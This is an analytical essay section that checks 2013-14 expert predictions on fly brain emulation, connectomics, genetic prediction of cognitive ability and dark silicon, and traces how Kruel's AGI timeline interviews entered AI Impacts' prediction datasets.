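Language models might well pass 80% on either library by now, but probably not on 2013 hardware. Urban ruled out faster hardware so that the prediction would measure better methods, but this also excluded the kind of method that made his textbook prediction come true early.

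### Koene on the fruit fly

In March 2014, Muehlhauser asked Koene to guess when scientists would successfully emulate the brain of *Drosophila*, the fruit fly, and let him choose what "successfully" meant. Koene answered in two stages. In 5 to 7 years it might be feasible to propose a project to map the brain and build a first, draft emulation. The project itself would then take 8 to 10 years. The stages add up as follows:

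shortest: 5 + 8 = 13 years
longest: 7 + 10 = 17 years

That gives 2027 to 2031. Koene's own total was 15 to 17 years, or 2029 to 2031, and he didn't explain why he left out the shorter times. He also called this the earliest date to expect an emulation, so he will have been too cautious if the first one arrives in 2027, but not wrong if it arrives in 2040.

Koene's guess depended on his assumption that methods for recording the activity of neurons would advance as fast over the next five years as work on connectomes, which are maps of the connections between neurons, had over the previous five. He needed both to work out what each part of the brain does to the signals passing through it. He thought a group working on recording methods might make advances at about that rate, but he never said how to measure progress in either field, so it is hard to tell whether the assumption held.

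Progress on wiring has been excellent. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps a male fly's entire central nervous system. Their 2025 preprint counts 166,691 neurons. The map includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body, so researchers can now connect a simulated brain to a simulated body.

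People soon posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined how these demonstrations worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The maker of the demonstration using Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music, said the system was overtrained on one track and couldn't play others. Other projects train a flexible controller on top of the connectome, so the connectome itself contributes little.

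More serious models exist. Mineault describes one that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, in which each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. All the neurons have identical properties. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is

w × Aᵢⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses between them, negative if the connection is inhibitory, and w is a single constant for the whole brain that the researchers chose by trial and error. Even this very crude model produced simple behaviours. But a count of synapses doesn't give the strength or delay of each one, or the electrical properties of each neuron. Recording what neurons do is one way to find such things out, which is why Koene wanted activity maps as well.

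### What would count as a fly emulation

The 2024 model may already qualify as Koene's "draft version" if the term is read loosely, five years before his earliest date, but nobody is close to meeting a strict reading. Sandberg (2014) defined whole brain emulation in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* as a simulation with a one-to-one relationship to the functions of the real brain, along with an adequate real or virtual body.

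Koene wanted something less exact than a perfect copy, and told Muehlhauser that reproducing the timing and patterns of neurons' electrical spikes may often be enough. A reasonable test in this spirit is to connect the simulated brain to a simulated body, put it in situations not used to fit the model, and see whether it behaves like a fly. The prediction remains open by this test. Mineault wrote in September 2026 that a full loop from sensation to movement, using an intact connectome, was still a research problem. Koene's range begins in about three years and ends in about five, and he may turn out to be roughly right.

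### Hayworth on mice and people

In *Ken Hayworth on brain emulation prospects* (2014), Muehlhauser asked which research projects could show substantial progress toward whole brain emulation in the next ten years. Hayworth, then a senior scientist at the Janelia research campus, proposed a way to preserve and stain an entire mouse brain and cut it into tiny blocks without losing any tissue. Hundreds of cheap electron microscopes would then image whichever blocks researchers needed. He thought this was "tractable over a ten year time frame" with enough funding.

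The ten years ended in September 2024. Two years later, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) still described the male fly's map as the largest brain map to date, so nobody had completed one for a mouse. The prediction didn't quite fail, because Hayworth said the project was feasible but didn't say anyone would pay for it. He also wanted to image chosen circuits across the brain, not necessarily map every connection.

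He also expected better images and algorithms to make tracing neurons by hand unnecessary, though he gave no date. At the time, most methods cut tissue into slices more than 20 nanometres thick, while a neuron's fibres can narrow to less than 40. A fibre 40 nanometres wide would appear in only about two slices, making it easy to lose track of. Hayworth was working on a method that polishes away less than 5 nanometres between images, so the same fibre would appear in at least eight images.

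Janelia used this kind of imaging to map the male fly's central nervous system, and Hayworth is one of the map's authors. Software did the first tracing, but people still had to correct it. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, by MRC LMB, a Cambridge laboratory that worked on the map. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 88,000 hours, or about half an hour per neuron. Tracing is clearly much more automated than it was, but it is not yet "fully-automated" as Hayworth described.

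Hayworth said it was "ludicrous" to expect significant progress toward emulating a human brain in the next decade or two. His prediction has held for the first decade, unless one counts the work on flies as such progress, and the second decade ends in 2034. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

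### Hsu on genes and cognitive ability

Muehlhauser asked Hsu in August 2013 what the search for genes behind traits like height suggested about cognitive ability. Hsu expected steady progress as samples grew. He guessed that about a million genotypes, each paired with that person's test score, would be enough to find most of the additive variance, the variation between people that comes from genetic effects that add up.

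He made a second forecast in reply to Muehlhauser's question about embryo selection. Hsu said he had no particular insight into the reproductive technology. But he would be surprised if data on millions of people didn't produce a predictor that captured, say, 50% of the variance. A polygenic predictor of this kind estimates a trait from many genetic variants, each of small effect:

predicted score = constant + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

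Here x is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2) and b is its estimated effect.

Even a predictor that good would be fairly imprecise for one person. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so their variance is 15², or 225. Explaining half of it leaves 112.5, and the typical error is the square root of that:

15 × √0.5 ≈ 10.6 points

Hsu rounded this to 10. If someone's predicted score were 115, their actual score would have about a two-thirds chance of falling between 104 and 126. Guessing the average for everyone gives a typical error of 15 points, so the predictor would reduce the error by less than a third.

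One forecast can also come true without the other. If additive effects account for 60% of all the variation, finding "most" of them could mean explaining little more than 30% of it. If they account for less than half, no purely additive predictor can reach 50%, however large the sample.

The apparent accuracy of the forecast also depends on how researchers measure cognitive ability. Hsu's forecast was about *g*, the general factor behind scores on different tests, and he thought one well-known test might have a correlation of only about 0.8 with overall IQ. If its correlation with *g* is also 0.8, and the predictor is unrelated to the rest of the score, a predictor that explains 50% of the variance in *g* would explain only 0.8² × 50%, or 32%, of the variance in scores on that test. A result of 32% could therefore make a correct forecast look wrong.

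Judging Hsu's forecasts requires current figures for how many people have both a genotype and a test score on record, and for how much of the variation the best predictor explains in people outside the sample used to build it. Without these figures, it is unclear whether his condition has been met, so the table leaves his forecast unassessed. Hsu expected test scores to be the bottleneck, because over a million people would have genotypes within a few years but only a small fraction of them would have taken a suitable test.

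Samples that record only years of schooling shouldn't count toward Hsu's million samples, because schooling also depends on traits such as conscientiousness. Hsu did think the genetic variants in a large 2013 study of schooling probably affected cognitive ability.

### Esmaeilzadeh on chips that stay partly dark

In October 2013, Esmaeilzadeh told Muehlhauser that in less than a decade more than 50% of a chip "may be dark", or switched off at any given time to stay within the chip's power limit. Until the mid-2000s, engineers could double the number of transistors on a chip without using more power, because each smaller transistor needed about half as much. After that, the power each transistor needed began to fall more slowly than the transistor's size.

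Suppose that each new generation has twice as many transistors but that each transistor needs 70% as much power as before. Running them all would take 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times the power. With a fixed limit, only 1/1.4, or 71%, can run at once. After two generations it is 51%, and after three it is 36%. (These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how quickly a modest shortfall adds up.)

Manufacturers had responded to the power problem by putting more processor cores on each chip. When Muehlhauser asked what the studies suggested quantitatively, Esmaeilzadeh said that for programs that can use many cores at once, this would make chips 3.7 times faster over ten years (14% a year) on realistic assumptions and 7.9 times faster (23% a year) on very optimistic ones. Doubling every 18 months, roughly the historical pace, would have made them about 100 times faster. The forecast assumed no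 breakthrough in manufacturing or processor design. Esmaeilzadeh gave no probability for one, but said he had seen nothing ready to replace large-scale silicon manufacturing.

He was right that dark silicon would be a lasting problem. In April 2023, six months before the decade was up, the computer science blog post *Dark Silicon* explained that running all of a modern chip's transistors at once would melt it, so entire sections stay off. That supports the direction of his forecast but doesn't confirm the 50% figure. Checking the speed forecast would require comparing general-purpose processors from the start and end of the decade on the same parallel programs.

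The growth of computing for AI is weak evidence either way, because much of it has come from specialised chips. Esmaeilzadeh had named specialisation as one of the most promising ways around the problem, and gave graphics processors as an example. Baxt (2021) reported in *Shape-Shifting Accelerator Chips Offer Greener Way to Meet AI Demand* that he was by then designing such chips for AI data centres.

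## Where AI Impacts' interview-based timeline figures came from

AI Impacts is a research project that gathers evidence on when human-level AI might arrive. In December 2014, the last month of MIRI's series, it published timeline figures from expert interviews. Alexander Kruel had conducted those interviews, which were not part of MIRI's series. The two sets of interviews are easy to confuse because Muehlhauser owned the spreadsheet of Kruel's results, and the answers also went into a collection of predictions that carries MIRI's name. Muehlhauser's 2012 dialogues add to the confusion because one of their three guests also answered Kruel's questions and another, Goertzel, returned for MIRI's series.

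| Collection | Interviewer | Date | Guests | Asked when AGI would arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 dialogues | Muehlhauser | January to July 2012 | Goertzel, Wang, Hibbard | Not in those with Goertzel and Hibbard |
| Kruel interviews | Kruel | 2011 to about 2012 | 37 experts in areas related to AI | Yes |
| MIRI interviews | Mostly Muehlhauser | July 2013 to December 2014 | Experts in many fields (70 interviews) | Not in the eight complete transcripts discussed earlier |

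### Dates in the 2012 dialogues

*Muehlhauser Interview Series On AGI* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists exchanges with Goertzel, Pei Wang of Temple University, and Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. These exchanges are closer to written debates than to interviews.

*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser, 2012) opens with a list of points on which Muehlhauser thought he and Goertzel agreed, including "AGI is likely this century". Goertzel did not dispute that point. Wang also accepted the list, although Muehlhauser (2012) noted that this depended on what the statements meant. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Hibbard agreed too, but added that the statements were predictions "and hence uncertain".

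The only other date for AGI was even vaguer. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Muehlhauser (2012) thought he and Goertzel agreed that AGI far more capable than people would arrive "in the next century or two", or by about 2212.

Most of the argument was about danger. Goertzel objected to what he called the "Scary Idea", that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of Friendliness is almost certain to kill everyone. MIRI's staff had told him that a mind picked at random would almost never be friendly, and he replied that nobody was proposing to build one. Muehlhauser conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him.

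Hibbard worried more about AI that serves a rich and powerful minority. He thought any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity could also learn what humans value. Muehlhauser answered that the ability to learn human values doesn't give a machine a motive to act on them, which seems right. But Hibbard also made an observation that has held up well. He said linguists had spent generations writing down the rules of language, but programs that learned statistically from large amounts of real text worked better. He suspected that nobody could write down human values as rules either.

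### Kruel's question and the answers

According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), Kruel asked each expert for the years by which they would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI "roughly as good as humans (or better, perhaps unevenly)" at programming, engineering, mathematics and science. He told them to assume favourable political and economic conditions and no global catastrophe that halted progress.

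Twenty of the 37 gave all three years. The median answers were:

- 10% chance by 2025
- 50% chance by 2035
- 90% chance by 2070

These medians leave out 17 people, nearly half the group of 37. The median of 37 answers is the nineteenth in order, so if the missing 17 had all named later years than everyone else, the group's median 50% year would be the second-latest of the 20 that Kruel collected. If they had all named earlier years, it would be the second-earliest. Neither extreme is likely, but the 2035 figure describes only the people who were willing to give numbers, and they may differ from the rest.

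Seven more interviewees gave enough detail for the MIRI dataset, bringing the total to 27. AI Impacts classed them as 10 AGI researchers, 13 other AI researchers, one futurist and three people who fitted none of these groups. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median 50% year is 2031 for Kruel's AGI researchers and 2062 for his other AI researchers, so a different mix of interviewees could have made his headline figure decades later.

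He also asked how likely human extinction was if someone built a self-improving AGI that was not provably safe. Most respondents seem to have found extinction implausible. Brandon Rohrer said less than 1%, and Pat Hayes said zero and called the idea ludicrous. Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance, but not that they would die out. Wang, the only person known to be in both Kruel's series and the 2012 dialogues, didn't think it made much sense to talk about a probability here.

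### How the answers entered the MIRI dataset

MIRI had commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to collect public predictions about when AI would arrive. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of MIRI then analysed and categorised them. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, they used 95 of these predictions to argue that there are good theoretical reasons to expect such forecasts to be poor, and that the experts do contradict each other.

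AI Impacts cut the 95 entries to 65. It removed duplicates, survey averages entered as one person's view, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI. It also added some predictions. Kruel's interviews fall between a survey and a set of public statements, so AI Impacts counted them as both.

That double counting weakens AI Impacts' finding that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. One would expect such a gap if people with exciting views are keener to publish them. But the statements made since 2000 come from only 41 people, by AI Impacts' count: 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 others. If all 27 of Kruel's interviewees stayed in the edited dataset, they make up about two-thirds of that group, including 10 of the 13 AGI researchers. Comparing Kruel's survey with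 the dataset would then largely compare his interviewees' answers with themselves. The other surveys are better evidence, and they also gave later dates or showed no clear difference. For example, a survey of people at a 2009 AGI conference gave a median 7 years later than comparable statements.

Nothing indicates that AI Impacts used the MIRI interviews of 2013–14. It does not mention them in its account of the dataset or on its page about Kruel. The interviews can't have been in the original dataset, because Armstrong and Sotala used that dataset in a 2012 paper. AI Impacts doesn't name the predictions it added later, so a remark by one of Muehlhauser's guests could be among them. The guests he never asked to predict a date are unlikely sources, though.

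MIRI and AI Impacts worked together. MIRI promised in its review of 2014 that there would be further articles for AI Impacts until the money earmarked for them ran out. Grace (2015) thanked MIRI for collecting the predictions in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*.

### Turning a remark into a year

Because people rarely state forecasts in a standard form, AI Impacts recorded for each one a year by which it implies AI is more likely than not, a year by which it implies AI is less likely than not, or both. For example, "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only a year by which AI is unlikely. The medians across the dataset were 2037 for AI being likely and 2033 for its being unlikely. Armstrong and Sotala, who instead estimated a single middle date for each statement, got a median of 2030.

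Goertzel is a good test of how much these rules matter. Suppose someone wants to check his AGI forecasts and starts with "AGI is likely this century", which he accepted in January 2012. By AI Impacts' rule, the entry is 2100. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have read "within" a period as pointing to its midpoint, and that would give

2012 + (2100 − 2012) / 2 = 2056

The two entries are 44 years apart, and Goertzel may have believed neither. In the same dialogue he said that the Singularity, a time of extremely rapid change that many futurists expect advanced AI to bring, "is probably near". His basic reasons, he said, were similar to those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, although he found Kurzweil's extrapolations overconfident. "Near" suggests a date well before 2100, but he didn't give one.

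His other statements from 2012 are also hard to check. He said his own AGI design, OpenCog, was "maybe 50% implemented". He had a strong intuition that it could reach human-level intelligence, but he told Muehlhauser that he could fully defend only the weaker claim that this was plausible. Large language models, not OpenCog, have since become the leading method. This counts somewhat against his intuition but doesn't refute it, since he set no deadline and was talking about a finished system. He also suggested that "in 100 years", or by 2112, the smartest beings on Earth would have a rigorous understanding of intelligence.

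The 2013 interview doesn't help track Goertzel's forecasts, because it was about starting a research field. His more recent doubts about scaling up language models don't help either, since someone can reject the leading method and still expect AGI soon by another. Tracking his forecasts from 2012 to 2026 would require several statements that each gave a year, a probability and a definition of AGI, to check whether the predicted time remaining shrank as the years passed. Across the whole MIRI dataset, it hardly shrank. People writing before and after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future, apart from six especially optimistic predictions made before 1980.

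### Muehlhauser's own estimate

Muehlhauser had set out his own views two months before the MIRI series began, in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013). The article opens with a burst of press interest, including a claim by Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones* that AI will be as smart as humans by 2040. Muehlhauser was far less sure, and concluded that nobody should be confident that human-level AI is less than 30 years away (before 2043) or more than 100 years away (after 2113).

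*Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 discussion guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his reasons. He suspected that surveys of AI experts over-sample optimists, perhaps so badly that the surveys are of little use. Research on forecasting also suggests that experts are bad at this kind of prediction. Trends in computer hardware are easier to extrapolate, but AI also needs software, which seemed to be the main bottleneck. Software improves less smoothly than hardware, and its progress is hard to measure well. Events such as the end of Moore's law, a societal collapse or a change in the incentives for developers could also speed up or slow down progress.

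This makes it less surprising that he didn't ask his guests for dates. If he thought expert surveys were close to useless, a few more guesses from people he had picked himself would hardly have helped. He did think forecasts could improve, and suggested giving explicit numbers, combining many people's predictions, breaking the problem into parts and looking for concrete signposts. In a later review for the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser added that it is probably easier to forecast what machines will be able to do than how they will do it. Urban's textbook prediction fits this, since he was right about the result and partly wrong about the method.

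### Why interview answers don't add up to a survey

In a survey, everyone in a defined group answers the same question, so the median answer is some evidence of what that group thinks. Muehlhauser wrote different questions for each guest, so pooling their remarks about the future would mix answers about fruit flies, computer chips and mathematics textbooks.

Even answers about AGI may not be comparable, partly because the term has no agreed definition. Another reason, which AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out, is that one person may "predict" the year when AI becomes more likely than not, while another means the year when it is almost certain.

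The wording of a question can change the answer by a century or more. The economist Robin Hanson asked researchers how far their part of AI had come in the past 20 years, as a fraction of the distance still to go. Most said 10% or less. At a steady pace, that leaves

20 years / 0.10 = 200 years

or longer, as *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* notes, whereas researchers asked directly for a date usually name one within a few decades. It is hard to see how both can be right unless progress speeds up a lot, and Hanson's respondents tended to say that it wasn't speeding up.

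The choice of guests is a problem for Kruel's interviews too, even though he asked everyone much the same question. A commenter on *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* wrote that his series was somewhat better than polls at AGI conferences because he also approached people in mainstream AI, but that it was still not representative. People who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to work on it. In the MIRI dataset, the median date predicted by AGI researchers since 2000 is 18 years earlier than the median from other AI researchers. Some of that gap could reflect AGI researchers' better knowledge of the field, and AI Impacts had not checked whether they had made their predictions earlier. Still, AI Impacts expected pooled predictions to be too optimistic, by on the order of decades.

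Muehlhauser's choice of guests would be even harder to correct for, because he had many different reasons for choosing them. Ben Goertzel, the sharpest critic of MIRI in the 2012 dialogues, was himself a former director of research there, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ben Goertzel* (2020).

### Kruel's medians against later surveys and today's AI

Kruel's medians were not unusual for their time. AI researchers surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the same three probabilities. In a much larger survey in 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues put the chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

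The 12-year gap between Kruel's 2035 and the 2023 survey's 2047 doesn't show that experts had become more pessimistic. "Every possible task" is a much higher bar than rough parity in four technical fields. The later group was also broader, and 2047 falls between the 2031 of Kruel's AGI researchers and the 2062 of his other AI researchers. Wording also affected the answers within the 2023 survey. The 50% year for machines fully automating every occupation was 2116, although a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. Opinion was also changing quickly. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date for every task at 2060.

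By late 2026, AI had come close to meeting Kruel's definition in at least two of his four fields. The leading systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, and they have proved mathematical results that specialists had sought for decades. Science and engineering are harder to judge. Anthropic's agents can design and run their own experiments, but people still choose the problems, and much of the work in both fields is physical. Kruel's definition allows for uneven ability ("perhaps unevenly"), and today's systems are very uneven, so the wording strengthens the case that AI has already reached the threshold.

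Suppose it did so in 2026. Kruel's medians rise from 10% in 2025 to 50% in 2035, so if the probability grows evenly in between, they give

10% + 40% / 10 = 14%

for AI arriving by the end of 2026. It would have come earlier than the typical respondent expected, but not so early as to show that the forecast was unreasonable, since things with a 14% chance happen about one time in seven. If AI instead reaches the threshold in the early 2030s, the median will look very good. People who agree on everything that AI can do today could still disagree about which of these has happened, because Kruel never specified a test for "roughly as good as humans".
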